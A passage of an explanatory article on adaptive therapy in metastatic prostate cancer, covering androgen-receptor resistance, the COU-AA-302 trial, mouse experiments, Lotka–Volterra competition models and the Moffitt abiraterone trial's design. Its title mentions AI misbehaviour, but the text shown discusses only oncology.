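# Adaptive therapy in metastatic prostate cancer: the trials, their evidence, and whether containment is a model for tolerating AI misbehaviour

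## What is metastatic prostate cancer, and why do the drugs that control it stop working?

In adaptive therapy, the doctor gives a cancer drug until the tumour has shrunk by a set amount, stops, and starts again only once the tumour has grown back. The standard schedule, continuous therapy, gives the full dose every day until the cancer progresses. The reason for pausing is that cells the drug can suppress (sensitive cells) compete with cells it cannot (resistant cells), and may hold them in check as long as enough sensitive cells survive. The best-known test of adaptive therapy is a small trial of the drug abiraterone at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, in men whose prostate cancer had spread and no longer responded to ordinary hormone treatment. How much that trial can show depends largely on the disease and on how oncologists decide that a drug has stopped working.

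### A cancer that depends on testosterone

Doctors diagnose prostate cancer more often than any other cancer in men, usually while it is still inside the prostate. At that stage, surgery or radiotherapy can cure it, and some men need only regular checks. Cancer that has spread, most often to bone and lymph nodes, is called metastatic. Van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, describe metastatic prostate cancer as generally incurable. Aurilio, Cimadamore and colleagues (2020), in *Androgen Receptor Signaling Pathway in Prostate Cancer*, put five-year survival at nearly 100% for localised disease and 30% for metastatic disease. Treatment therefore aims to extend life and reduce symptoms. Because the standard schedule does not offer a cure, patients do not give one up by following a schedule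 that deliberately leaves some cancer cells alive.

At diagnosis, about 80 to 90% of prostate cancers depend on androgens, the male sex hormones, mainly testosterone. Testosterone and its derivative dihydrotestosterone bind to a protein in the cell called the androgen receptor. The receptor then moves into the nucleus, pairs with another copy of itself and attaches to stretches of DNA that control genes for cell division and survival. Without androgens, most of these cells stop dividing or die.

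Androgen deprivation therapy (ADT) stops the testes from supplying testosterone, either by surgery or, more commonly, by injections of a drug such as leuprolide that shuts down the hormonal signal to the testes. The usual target is a blood testosterone below 50 nanograms per decilitre, compared with several hundred in a healthy man. Oncologists call the cancer castration-sensitive as long as ADT alone controls it.

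This control does not last. Van de Weerdt and colleagues call later progression inevitable, and *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017), the first report of the Moffitt trial, states that it happens in nearly all men. A cancer that grows although testosterone remains below 50 is castration-resistant. The terms for sensitive and resistant disease may be replaced. *Trial Design and Objectives for Patients With Prostate Cancer* (Armstrong, Morris and colleagues, 2026) recommends, on behalf of an international panel, describing tumours by their sensitivity or resistance to "androgen pathway modulation", partly because tumours differ in their response to hormone treatment from the start. The trials so far use the older terms.

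### Abiraterone, and the ways around it

"Castration-resistant" is a slightly misleading name, since most of these tumours still depend on the androgen receptor but get hormone from other sources. The adrenal glands make some androgen, and Zhang and colleagues describe a common change in which tumour cells produce more CYP17A1, an enzyme needed to make testosterone, and so replenish the hormone inside the tumour. ADT acts on the testes, so it doesn't stop production from these other sources.

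Abiraterone is a tablet that irreversibly blocks the enzyme CYP17A1 throughout the body. Men keep taking ADT alongside it because a rise in luteinising hormone, which stimulates the testes, can otherwise overcome the drug. This happened in men with working testes in the drug's first trials, according to *Proof of Concept to Clinical Confirmation*, a review of trial designs for targeted drugs. So a man who pauses abiraterone in a trial like Moffitt's is still on ADT. Men also take a low dose of the steroid prednisone, because blocking CYP17A1 lowers cortisol and raises other adrenal hormones that increase blood pressure and deplete potassium.

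Tumours become resistant to these drugs in several ways, and in most of them the androgen receptor stays active. Aurilio and colleagues report extra copies of the receptor gene in 20 to 30% of treated and castration-resistant tumours, which lets cells grow on the traces of hormone that remain. In other tumours the receptor gene mutates. One mutation, T877A, occurs in around 30% of metastatic castration-resistant cancers and lets progesterone, and even some drugs designed to block the receptor, activate it. Some cells make a shortened receptor, AR-V7, that lacks the part that binds hormone and is always active, so lowering testosterone further has no effect on it. There is no reliable estimate of how many castration-resistant cancers contain AR-V7, as figures range from 19% to 70% depending on the test.

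Cancer cells can also stop depending on the androgen receptor. Another protein, probably the glucocorticoid receptor, may switch on the same genes, or the cells may become neuroendocrine cells, which make little or no androgen receptor. Men whose cancer becomes neuroendocrine have a very poor prognosis. Aurilio and colleagues estimate that this change occurs in about a quarter of men with metastatic disease.

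Some of this resistance apparently exists before treatment starts. Laboratories have detected AR-V7 transcripts in untreated prostate cancers and even in benign prostate tissue, at lower levels than in castration-resistant disease. This suggests that the drug partly selects cells that were already there. It removes the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones with fewer competitors, an effect biologists call competitive release. Selection explains the neuroendocrine change less well, because the treatment itself seems to push cells from one type into another.

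### How doctors judge that a drug has failed

Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein that prostate cells, cancerous or not, release into the blood. The test is cheap and quick, and doctors use the result as a rough measure of tumour burden. They also have a formal rule for when PSA shows that treatment is failing. *Association of metformin use with metabolic trajectories and disease progression*, a study of men on ADT, gives the rule as a rise of at least 25% and at least 2 nanograms per millilitre above the lowest value, confirmed by a second test at least three weeks later. A man whose PSA fell from 40 to 4 would reach the threshold at 6, while one whose PSA fell only to 20 would reach it at 25. Adaptive therapy deliberately lets PSA climb back, so nearly every patient would count as progressing at the first pause, and adaptive trials need a different definition of PSA progression.

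A more basic weakness of PSA as a guide to dosing is that it can fall by half without the tumour shrinking by half. The androgen receptor switches on the PSA gene, so a drug that deprives the receptor of androgen lowers PSA both by killing cancer cells and by making the surviving cells produce less of it.

Scans and PSA can also disagree. In ARCHES, a trial of the related drug enzalutamide in castration-sensitive disease, 67% of the men whose cancer progressed on scans had no rise in PSA, according to *Low PSA radiographic disease progression on C11‐choline PET*. *Assessment of Different Castration Resistance Definitions and Staging Modalities* reports that, of 356 men who became castration-resistant, 35% progressed by PSA only, 23% on scans only and 42% by both. Median PSA at that point was 2 in the scans-only group and 15 in the PSA-only group. *Disease progression patterns and association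 of prostate-specific antigen level with risk* offers two explanations: the tumour may stop making PSA when it undergoes the neuroendocrine change, or the drug may suppress PSA directly while the tumour grows. Errors in the other direction are less serious. PSA can rise briefly and then fall while treatment continues, and Armstrong and colleagues do not count such a flare as progression.

Radiographic progression means growth or spread on scans. Radiologists measure soft-tissue lesions on CT or MRI under a standard set of rules called RECIST. For bone, they count new lesions on a bone scan, and two are usually enough. Healing bone can also light up, so the rule for early scans is stricter. In the trial protocol *Abiraterone acetate plus LHRH therapy versus abiraterone acetate while sparing LHRH therapy*, two new lesions in the first 12 weeks count as progression only if a scan at least six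 weeks later shows two more.

Treatment does not always end when progression is recorded. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish the need to record progression consistently in a trial from the decision to stop a drug, and they support continuing the drug for as long as the patient benefits.

### The benchmark: COU-AA-302

The standard figures for continuous abiraterone before chemotherapy come from COU-AA-302, a phase 3 trial, the kind of large comparative trial regulators rely on. *Abiraterone in Metastatic Prostate Cancer without Previous Chemotherapy* (Ryan, Smith and colleagues, 2013) reports that the trial enrolled 1,088 men with metastatic castration-resistant disease, few or no symptoms and no spread to organs such as the liver. It randomly assigned 546 of them to abiraterone plus prednisone and 542 to placebo plus prednisone, and neither the men nor their doctors knew who was taking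 which. The survival row below comes from the final analysis, after a median follow-up of 49.2 months, in *Abiraterone acetate plus prednisone versus placebo plus prednisone in chemotherapy-naive men* (Ryan, Smith and colleagues, 2015).

| Outcome | Abiraterone | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to PSA progression | 11.1 months | 5.6 months | 0.49 (0.42–0.57) |
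| Median radiographic progression-free survival | 16.5 months | 8.3 months | 0.53 (0.45–0.62) |
| Median time to chemotherapy | 25.2 months | 16.8 months | 0.58 (0.49–0.69) |
| Median overall survival | 34.7 months | 30.3 months | 0.81 (0.70–0.93) |

The median time to progression is the point by which half the men have progressed, with an allowance for those not yet followed that long. Individual times vary widely. At 18 months, 155 of the 546 men on abiraterone were still in follow-up without radiographic progression. Long control on the ordinary schedule is therefore common, and a handful of men who do well for two years are not in themselves evidence for a new schedule. The 16.5-month median also counts deaths from any cause as progression and relies on the treating investigators' own reading of the scans. The men had scans every 8 weeks at first and every 12 weeks later, which limits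 how precisely anyone can date a progression.

The hazard ratio compares the rates at which events happen in the two groups at any given moment. A ratio of 0.53 means that, among men who had not yet progressed, those on abiraterone were about half as likely to progress in the next week as those on placebo. If the ratio stays constant, the proportion still free of progression on the drug equals the proportion on placebo raised to the power of the hazard ratio. At 8.3 months, half the placebo group was still free of progression, so the expected share on abiraterone is 0.5 to the power 0.53, or 69%.

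A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the trial were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. Its width depends almost entirely on the number of events. With equal groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is roughly 2 divided by the square root of that number. COU-AA-302 had 607 radiographic progressions or deaths and a hazard ratio of 0.53, for which the formula gives an interval of 0.45 to 0.62, matching the published one. With 25 events, the same ratio would have had an interval of 0.24 to 1.16, from a fourfold reduction in risk to a slight increase.

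Overall survival, the time from randomisation to death from any cause, is the outcome that matters most to patients and the hardest to improve. At the 2013 analysis the hazard ratio for death was 0.75, but the p-value of 0.01 missed the threshold of 0.001 set for that interim analysis. The monitoring committee had by then recommended unblinding the trial and offering abiraterone to the placebo group. By the final analysis 44% of the placebo group had taken it, and survival was still 4.4 months longer in the abiraterone group.

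Van de Weerdt and colleagues object that the comparison overstates the benefit of abiraterone. They argue that the control group should have had docetaxel, because this chemotherapy was standard at the time and 36% of the placebo group already had mild to moderate pain. They also think that every control patient should have received abiraterone on progression. These are fair criticisms of the gap between the two groups, but they don't affect the medians of 11.1 and 16.5 months in the abiraterone group, which Zhang and colleagues compared with the results of their adaptive therapy patients. A bigger problem for Zhang and colleagues' comparison is that PSA fell by half or more in only 62% of the men on abiraterone, so the medians include many men on whom the drug had little effect.

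Researchers disagree about whether delaying radiographic progression lengthens life. Armstrong and colleagues describe a moderate to strong association between radiographic progression-free survival and overall survival across phase 3 trials in prostate cancer. Van de Weerdt and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 143 randomised trials in advanced prostate cancer that did not validate any such measure as a substitute for survival or quality of life. The correlation of 0.72 that Ryan and colleagues report was measured among men within one trial, so it cannot show whether a treatment that delays progression will also lengthen life.

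### What randomisation protects against

Doctors tend to give gentler drugs to some patients and harsher ones to others, and the patients' prospects differ before treatment begins. *Efficacy and safety of abiraterone acetate plus prednisone vs. cabazitaxel* compared abiraterone with a chemotherapy drug, without randomisation, in men who had already had docetaxel. Abiraterone seemed to cut the risk of progression by 43% and the risk of death by 60%. After adjustment for age, tumour grade and three blood measures linked to prognosis, the hazard ratios were 1.12 for progression and 0.91 for death, and neither differed significantly from 1. The apparent benefit probably came from differences between the patients who received each drug.

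This kind of adjustment works only for differences that researchers measured. Random assignment also balances the unmeasured differences between groups on average, and does so more reliably in larger trials. It gives both groups the same starting date and scanning schedule, which matters when the outcome is a date. But it does not make the patients typical, and the men in COU-AA-302 were fitter than many patients in ordinary practice.

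### Abiraterone has moved earlier

The US regulator approved abiraterone in 2011 for use after chemotherapy, in 2012 for use before it and in 2018 for castration-sensitive disease. The 2018 approval followed trials in men just starting hormone treatment. In LATITUDE, which enrolled 1,199 high-risk men, median survival was 53.3 months with abiraterone and ADT and 36.5 months with ADT alone. Among the metastatic patients in STAMPEDE, the corresponding medians were 79 and 46 months. PEACE-1 extended the approach to men who were also having docetaxel. American and European guidelines now include this earlier use.

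Van de Weerdt and colleagues accept that the drugs work but dispute how much men gain from getting them early. Of the men in LATITUDE's control group who had further treatment, 78% never received abiraterone, so the trial mostly compared early abiraterone with none, when the useful comparison would have been with later abiraterone. They think it is still justifiable to hold the drug back in men who can have chemotherapy.

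The shift to earlier treatment has left fewer patients like those in COU-AA-302 and the Moffitt trial, who had castration-resistant cancer but had not yet taken abiraterone. A man whose cancer becomes castration-resistant today has often already had abiraterone or a similar drug, and switching from one to the other brings little benefit. Some patients still reach this stage without having had these drugs, since recent surveys of practice find that early use is limited even in rich countries. Meanwhile, the median time men spend on drugs of this class has grown from about 7 months after chemotherapy to as much as 58 months in castration-sensitive disease, so a safe pause could now spare them more side effects and cost.

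## Why might leaving treatable cancer cells alive delay resistance?

Pausing a drug to reduce side effects and costs would be worthwhile if the pause did no harm. In 2009, Robert Gatenby, who builds mathematical models of cancer at Moffitt, argued that pausing can also keep a cancer treatable for longer, because the full dose kills the drug-sensitive cells that hold the resistant ones back. He published the argument first in a Nature essay, *A change of strategy in the war on cancer* (2009), and then, with a model and an experiment in mice, in *Adaptive Therapy* (Gatenby, Silva and colleagues, 2009).

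### What farmers learned from a moth

Gatenby took the idea from pest control. The main example in Project Syndicate's *Does curing cancer kill patients*, a popular version of the essay, is the diamondback moth, a crop pest. Farmers tried to eradicate it with insecticides, but by the late 1980s biologists had found strains resistant to every insecticide then known. Most farmers now spray only when the infestation passes a set level, and tolerate the remaining moths. This approach, integrated pest management, has been standard practice since the 1970s, according to The Last Word on Nothing's *Controlling Cancer with Evolution* (2016).

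Soon after the work appeared, the surgical oncologist David Gorski reviewed it in Science-Based Medicine's *Applying evolutionary principles to cancer treatment*. He quotes an interview in which Gatenby describes a farmer who sprays only three-quarters of a field. Insects that the spray would have killed survive in the untreated quarter, spread back over the field and stop the resistant ones from taking over. With insects, part of the benefit comes from mating, since a resistant insect that breeds with a sensitive one may have offspring that the spray can kill. Cancer cells don't mate, so the sensitive cells in a tumour can help only by taking up space and nutrients that resistant cells would otherwise use.

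The hope of turning cancer into a chronic disease is older than Gatenby's papers. Gorski points out that Judah Folkman, who studied how tumours get their blood supply, had proposed it by the mid-1990s. Gatenby added the claim that trying to kill every cancer cell can make matters worse. He did not apply this to cancers that aggressive chemotherapy reliably cures, such as Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer, and he did not want researchers to stop looking for other cures.

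### The chain of reasoning

The argument assumes that a tumour contains some resistant cells before treatment. This is plausible for chemotherapy, because most of a cell's defences against a toxic drug need no new mutation, only more of a protein its genes already encode. The evidence for prostate cancer is that laboratories have found AR-V7, the always-active receptor, in untreated tumours.

Gatenby then argues that resistant cells are rare before treatment because resistance puts them at a disadvantage. Many cells survive chemotherapy by pumping the drug out. Enriquez-Navas, Kam and colleagues (2016), in *Exploiting evolutionary principles to prolong tumor control*, estimate that these pumps use up to a third of the cell's energy, which leaves less for dividing and brings no benefit when the drug is absent. There is good laboratory evidence for this disadvantage in some cell lines. According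 to *In Silico Investigations of Multi-Drug Adaptive Therapy Protocols*, ordinary MCF7 breast cancer cells overtake a line resistant to the drug doxorubicin within a few generations if there is no drug in the dish. The resistant line also tends to lose its resistance unless researchers keep adding doxorubicin.

The evidence that resistance carries a cost is much weaker for abiraterone. In *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, the follow-up report on the Moffitt trial, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that nobody has data on the molecular changes behind abiraterone resistance in these men. They infer the cost from the relative numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, as ecologists do when they cannot measure fitness directly. Every man in the trial had seen his PSA halve on abiraterone, so they reason that sensitive cells must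 have been in the majority beforehand, and therefore fitter. That is a reasonable guess, but resistant cells could also be few because they had only recently appeared. A fall in PSA is also an imperfect measure of the fall in cell numbers, because abiraterone makes surviving cells produce less PSA.

Gorski also points out that resistant bacteria have not disappeared when doctors stopped using an antibiotic, because later mutations made up for the disadvantage of being resistant. He would not be surprised if cancer cells adapted in the same way. *Adaptive cancer therapy*, a 2025 review, calls this disadvantage the "hypothetical basis" of the competition between drug-sensitive and resistant cells.

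Part of the argument holds even if resistance doesn't make cells less fit. *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support*, a 2023 review, describes competition for space and resources as the central assumption and reduced fitness in resistant cells as a possible addition. Models that leave out this reduced fitness can show how far competition alone could delay resistance.

Gatenby and Brown (2020), in *The Evolution and Ecology of Resistance in Cancer Therapy*, describe two steps that must happen before resistance matters to a patient. Cells must first acquire the machinery to survive the drug, a step researchers have studied widely. The survivors must then multiply until they make up a dangerous share of the tumour. Gatenby thinks doctors can do little about the first step but may be able to slow the second. Continuous full-dose therapy speeds up the second step because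 it kills nearly all the sensitive cells, which frees the resistant ones from competition (competitive release).

Pausing treatment is meant to let drug-sensitive cells grow back and compete with resistant ones. If the doctor stops while many sensitive cells are still alive, the tumour regrows mostly from them, because they are fitter than resistant cells when there is no drug. By the time the tumour reaches its old size, it has roughly its old mixture of cells, and the same drug works again. But in the simulations behind the first trial report, Zhang and colleagues found that the resistant cells gained a little with every cycle, so treatment eventually failed, though sometimes only after 20 cycles. The patient also has to live with a larger tumour in the meantime, which is a real drawback if it is pressing on something or causing pain.

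### Mice with ovarian cancer

Gatenby and colleagues first simulated several schedules on tumours made of different mixtures of cells. About 1,100 days into treatment, tumours on the maximum tolerated dose were the largest and those on small, frequent, fixed doses were the smallest, but both groups eventually reached a lethal size. Tumours on adaptive therapy were still stable after 10,000 days, or 27 years.

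They then implanted human ovarian cancer in mice and treated it with carboplatin, a standard chemotherapy drug. The adaptive group started at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Every three days they measured the tumours and set each mouse's next dose. They gave nothing if the tumour's volume had changed by no more than 10%, and lowered the dose by 10 milligrams if the tumour had shrunk or had been stable for two or more measurements. If it had grown by more than 10%, they repeated the dose, and if it grew again, they raised it. They called the rule "a shot in the dark" because nobody had earlier experience to base it on.

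On the standard high-dose schedule, the tumours shrank quickly, then came back and killed the mice. On the adaptive schedule, the mice lived much longer, though they were not cured, and they needed less and less drug. In the experiment that Gorski reproduces, the dose fell from 50 to 10 over the first eight treatments and stayed at 10. The falling dose suggests the tumours had not become resistant, since a tumour full of resistant cells should have needed more drug.

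Gorski was impressed, but doubted that doctors could do the same for people. Measuring a tumour every few days and recalculating the dose is slow and expensive, most chemotherapy combines several drugs, and large tumours often need shrinking because they cause symptoms. He thought the idea had the best chance in cancers with a reliable blood marker, such as PSA for prostate cancer.

### Mice with breast cancer

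Enriquez-Navas and colleagues wanted to know whether the result held in other cancers, and whether doctors could simply skip doses, which would be easier than adjusting them. They implanted two human breast cancer lines in mice: MDA-MB-231, which is fast-growing and aggressive, and the slower, oestrogen-dependent MCF7. Once the tumours reached 250 to 300 cubic millimetres, the researchers randomly assigned the mice to one of four groups:

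| Group | Paclitaxel schedule |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Standard | 20 mg/kg twice a week for two and a half weeks, then stop |
| Dose adjustment | Start at 20 mg/kg; halve the dose if the tumour shrinks by 20% or more between scans, raise it by half if it grows by 20% or more (never above 20 mg/kg); give nothing below 150 cubic millimetres |
| Dose skipping | 15 mg/kg whenever the tumour has grown by 25% or more over the last two scans; otherwise nothing |

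MRI scans twice a week guided both adaptive schedules. The researchers counted a mouse as having progressed when its tumour reached 1,000 cubic millimetres.

With MDA-MB-231, the median time to that size was 75.5 days without treatment, 108.5 days on the standard schedule and 109 days with dose skipping. With dose adjustment, only 2 of 12 mice reached it during the 155-day experiment. With MCF7, every mouse in the other three groups passed the limit, but only one did with dose adjustment. In 60 to 80% of the mice on dose adjustment, the tumour eventually shrank enough for the researchers to withhold the drug for weeks at a time.

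This is strong evidence that dose adjustment controlled these tumours better than a short standard course, but weaker evidence for Gatenby's explanation. The standard group had five injections and then nothing, while the adaptive mice were treated for as long as their tumours required, and the dose-adjustment group received more paclitaxel in total. Some of the gain may have come from more drug over a longer time. Enriquez-Navas and colleagues also could not track the sensitive and resistant cells separately during treatment, so they did not observe the competition that Gatenby's explanation depends on. They suggest another mechanism, that more of each dose may have reached the cancer cells because the tumours on dose adjustment had better blood flow and, in the MDA-MB-231 line, less dead tissue.

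Dose skipping failed in the mice, whose tumours often grew out of control after a single missed dose. Yet the Moffitt trial used a form of it, with men taking either the full dose of abiraterone or none. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues described this as a compromise, because finer adjustment would have needed more tests and clinic visits. Untreated MDA-MB-231 tumours doubled in about 20 days. A slower cancer leaves more time to react between tests, so skipping might still work in men, though the mouse experiments don't show that it does.

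Newer experiments provide some of the missing evidence about mechanism. Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer*, adapted the carboplatin dose in mice with ovarian cancer and lengthened survival without raising the average daily dose, which removes one of the doubts about the breast cancer study. Without the drug, resistant cells were less fit than sensitive ones and declined, both in the dish and in the mice. An earlier version of the work, *Adaptive therapy achieves long-term control of chemotherapy resistance*, describes mixing sensitive and resistant cells in equal numbers with few nutrients. One dose of carboplatin cut the share of sensitive cells, but once the drug had worn off, the sensitive cells outgrew the resistant ones again. This reproduced the whole proposed cycle in a dish, though with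 platinum chemotherapy rather than a hormone drug.

### The two equations

The model behind the prostate trial uses Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists developed for species that compete for the same resources. The 2017 version had three kinds of cell: those that need testosterone from outside, those that make their own, and those that need none. Cells of the first kind can live on testosterone that the second kind releases, so abiraterone harms both. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues therefore merged them into a single sensitive population, S, alongside a resistant population, R:

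dS/dt = b·rS·S·[1 − (S + aSR·R)/(10,000 − 9,000L)]

dR/dt = b·rR·R·[1 − (R + aRS·S)/10,000]

The left-hand sides are the changes in S and R per day. The remaining symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S, R | Numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, on an arbitrary scale | Change over time |
| rS, rR | Growth rates of sensitive and resistant cells, per day | 0.0156 and 0.0091 |
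| b | Scaling factor applied to both growth rates | 8 |
| aSR | Competition coefficient: how strongly one resistant cell slows the sensitive cells, compared with one more sensitive cell | 1 (assumed) |
| aRS | Competition coefficient: how strongly one sensitive cell slows the resistant cells, compared with one more resistant cell | About 6 |
| L | Whether the man is taking abiraterone | 1 on the drug, 0 off it |

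Zhang and colleagues assumed the value of aSR. They estimated the others from the men's PSA curves, assuming that every cell makes about the same amount of PSA.

Each square bracket measures how much room a population has left. It is close to 1 when the tumour is nearly empty, so cells grow at almost their full rate. It is 0 when the tumour is full, and when it is negative the population shrinks. The carrying capacity, 10,000, is the most cells of one type that the tumour can support. In the model, abiraterone's only effect is to lower this limit for sensitive cells, from 10,000 to 1,000. It has no direct effect on resistant cells.

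Resistance puts cells at two disadvantages in the model. Resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive cells, and competition between the two harms them more. Their number falls only if R + aRS·S is greater than 10,000, and this condition does not include their growth rate, rR. A low growth rate makes resistant cells increase or decrease more slowly, but only competition can turn an increase into a decrease.

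### A worked example

This example illustrates the equations and is not a forecast for any patient. If there are so few resistant cells that they barely affect the total, their number falls only while S is above 10,000 divided by aRS. That threshold is about 1,667 if aRS is 6, and 5,000 if aRS is 2. If aRS is 0.8, the threshold is 12,500, which is more than the tumour can hold, so the number of resistant cells never falls.

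With b = 8 and rR = 0.0091, resistant cells with no competition at all grow by about 7.3% a day. Multiplying that by the square bracket gives their daily growth rate at different numbers of sensitive cells:

| Sensitive cells (S) | aRS = 6 | aRS = 2 | aRS = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | −32% | −6% | +2% |
| 4,500 | −12% | +0.7% | +5% |
| 900 | +3% | +6% | +7% |

If a doctor starts abiraterone on a tumour with 9,000 sensitive cells and an aRS of 6, then stops when S has halved to 4,500, the bracket is 1 − 27,000/10,000, or −1.7, and resistant cells fall by about 12% a day. They fall faster as the sensitive cells recover. In the model, S is back at 9,000 after 19 days, and only about 1% of the resistant cells are left.

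If the doctor instead keeps treating until S is 900, the bracket is 1 − 5,400/10,000, or 0.46, and resistant cells grow by about 3% a day. On the drug, sensitive cells stop growing once the two types total 1,000, so S settles at 900 only when R has reached about 100. From then on, every additional resistant cell displaces a sensitive one. When R reaches 1,000, there is no room left for sensitive cells, and R grows by 6% to 7% a day, twice as fast as before. This faster growth is competitive release, and it happens without any change in the resistant cells themselves.

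A brief dip to 900 does little harm in this example, because S climbs back above the threshold in less than a week if treatment stops there. The harm comes from keeping the sensitive cells low. Zhang and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their simulations, where restarting late made little difference but stopping late often shortened control considerably. Stopping after a 20% fall in PSA worked better than the trial's rule of stopping after a 50% fall, and waiting for an 80% fall worked worse.

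The speeds in the example are unrealistic. On the drug, S falls from 9,000 to 4,500 in about a day, whereas PSA in patients takes weeks to halve. In the 2017 simulations, the adaptive schedule needed only about 1% of the continuous dose, far less than the men took, and Zhang and colleagues attributed the difference to the same instant response. The equations are better at predicting whether resistant cells will increase or decrease than at predicting when they will do so.

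Whether the resistant population grows or shrinks over repeated cycles depends on the competition coefficient aRS, and small changes in its value can change the predicted outcome. Before the trial, Zhang and colleagues assumed a value of about 2, and their simulations ended in progression after 2 to 20 cycles. With the later estimate of 6, three or four well-timed cycles bring the resistant population close to zero in the model, and control could in theory last indefinitely or even allow an attempt at cure. They note that competition coefficients in nature range from just above 1 to more than 100, so 6 is not unreasonable, but almost any estimate would fit that range.

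If aRS is 6, the equations cannot explain how resistant cells became so common in some men before treatment. Without the drug, sensitive cells grow faster than resistant ones at every tumour size below the ceiling, so the resistant share can only fall. Yet Zhang and colleagues estimate that resistant cells made up 25% and 30% of the tumour before treatment in two of the men on continuous abiraterone. Either the share had been even higher earlier, or resistant cells came from a source the model leaves out, such as new mutations or sensitive cells changing type. If that source keeps producing resistant cells during treatment, a few good cycles would not get rid of them.

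## What did the Moffitt abiraterone trial do, and what did it report?

Jingsong Zhang, an oncologist at Moffitt, ran the trial with the modeller Jessica Cunningham, the biologist Joel Brown and Gatenby. Moffitt funded it and treated all the men at its clinic in Tampa. Every man took abiraterone on and off, so the trial had no control group. The team compared the men with other Moffitt patients who had taken the drug continuously (the comparison cohort).

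The trial's registered aims (NCT02415621) were modest. According to MedPath's *Adaptive Abiraterone Therapy for Metastatic Castration Resistant Prostate Cancer*, a copy of the registry entry, the team planned to enrol 25 men, 10 black and 15 non-black. The main outcome was the proportion whose PSA still fell by half on abiraterone after two on–off cycles. The team planned to stop the trial early if fewer than 3 of the first 10 men completed two cycles. Time to radiographic progression, the result the trial became known for, was a secondary outcome. The entry now lists 19 participants.

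### Who could enter

The trial enrolled only men who had started abiraterone as standard care and whose PSA had then fallen by at least half from its level before the drug. In COU-AA-302, only 62% of men on abiraterone had a fall that large. Zhang and colleagues excluded men with smaller falls on ethical grounds, because their model gave no reason to expect that pausing the drug would help a man whose tumour barely responded.

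The remaining entry conditions resembled those of COU-AA-302. The men had metastatic castration-resistant cancer, blood testosterone below 50, few or no symptoms, no need for opioids for cancer pain, and no known spread to the liver or central nervous system. Oncologists grade general fitness on the ECOG scale, which starts at 0 for fully active and rises as fitness declines. COU-AA-302 accepted grades 0 and 1. The Moffitt trial also accepted grade 2, meaning that a man can look after himself and is up for more than half the day but cannot work.

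The registry and the published reports differ on whether men who had taken ketoconazole, an older drug that blocks the same enzyme as abiraterone, could join. This probably made no difference, because Zhang and colleagues report that the only treatment any of the men had received for castration-resistant disease before abiraterone was sipuleucel-T, an immunotherapy.

### The rules for stopping and restarting

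The dose was the standard one, 1,000 milligrams of abiraterone a day with 5 milligrams of prednisone twice a day. ADT continued throughout, including during the pauses. The men had a PSA test and a clinic visit about every four weeks, and a bone scan and a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis every 12 weeks. What the doctors did next depended on the results:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| PSA fell to half its pre-abiraterone level or lower | Stop abiraterone, and stop or taper prednisone |
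| PSA climbed back to its pre-abiraterone level | Restart both drugs |
| PSA did not fall by half after a restart | Continue abiraterone until scans show progression |
| Scans showed progression during a pause | Restart abiraterone; allow another pause once repeat scans show that the measurable tumours have shrunk and the others are stable |
| Scans showed progression, or the ECOG grade worsened, while the man was taking abiraterone | End his time in the trial |

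A man whose PSA was 40 before abiraterone would therefore stop the drug when his PSA fell to 20 and restart it when it returned to 40, however long each phase took. Both thresholds depended on each man's starting value, so men with very different PSA levels followed the same rule.

One objection to the comparison is that progression during a pause in treatment did not end a man's time in the trial, whereas men on continuous therapy had no pauses during which progression could be disregarded.

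Descriptions of the trial differ on when to restart abiraterone. The registry entry's summary gives a PSA rise of 50% or more as the trigger, but its treatment description gives a return to the pre-abiraterone level. The trial's cost study, *Budget Impact of Adaptive Abiraterone Therapy for Castration-Resistant Prostate Cancer* (Mason, Burkett and colleagues, 2020), describes restarting as soon as PSA rises above half the pre-abiraterone level. For a man whose PSA was 100 before abiraterone and 50 when he stopped, these rules would mean restarting at 75, at 100 or at just over 50. Both of Zhang's reports give the pre-abiraterone level, so the doctors probably followed that rule.

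Men often stayed on abiraterone after their PSA had halved, some for weeks or months, because the protocol also required scans to confirm that the tumour was shrinking or stable, and the scans were 12 weeks apart. In some of these men, PSA fell below 10% of its starting level. Based on simulations, Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the later failures to this overtreatment.

### The model used to design the trial

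The team designed the trial using the earlier version of its model, which has three cell types. T+ cells need testosterone from outside, TP ("testosterone producing") cells make their own, and T− cells need none. Zhang and colleagues call the T+ cells "cheaters" because they use the TP cells' testosterone without spending resources to make any themselves.

Each type grows according to an equation of the same form as before:

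dxᵢ/dt = rᵢ·xᵢ·[1 − (aᵢ₁·x₁ + aᵢ₂·x₂ + aᵢ₃·x₃)/Kᵢ]

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the numbers of T+, TP and T− cells. The equation applies to each cell type i, with its own growth rate rᵢ, carrying capacity Kᵢ and competition coefficients aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂ and aᵢ₃.

| Cell type | Growth rate per day | Carrying capacity off abiraterone | Carrying capacity on abiraterone |
|---|---|---|---|
| T+ | 0.028 | 1.5 for every TP cell | 0.5 for every TP cell |
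| TP | 0.036 | 10,000 | 100 |
| T− | 0.067 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The growth rates in the 2017 model come from three laboratory cell lines and were cut to a tenth of their measured values, because cells in a dish grow much faster than tumours in patients. The resistant T− cells grow fastest in this model, the reverse of what the team later estimated from the men's PSA. The T− cells are at a disadvantage only in competition with the other cell types.

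Nobody had measured the competition coefficients, so the team ranked them. From published work and the judgement of prostate oncologists they drew up six rules, such as that T− cells compete more strongly with TP cells than with T+ cells. They then assigned the values 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in every order that satisfied the rules. There were 22 such orders, and each produced a different tumour before treatment:

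- In 12, the tumour had no T− cells, and responded to abiraterone with a large fall in PSA.
- In 4, it had a small proportion of T− cells, and responded well but briefly to continuous treatment.
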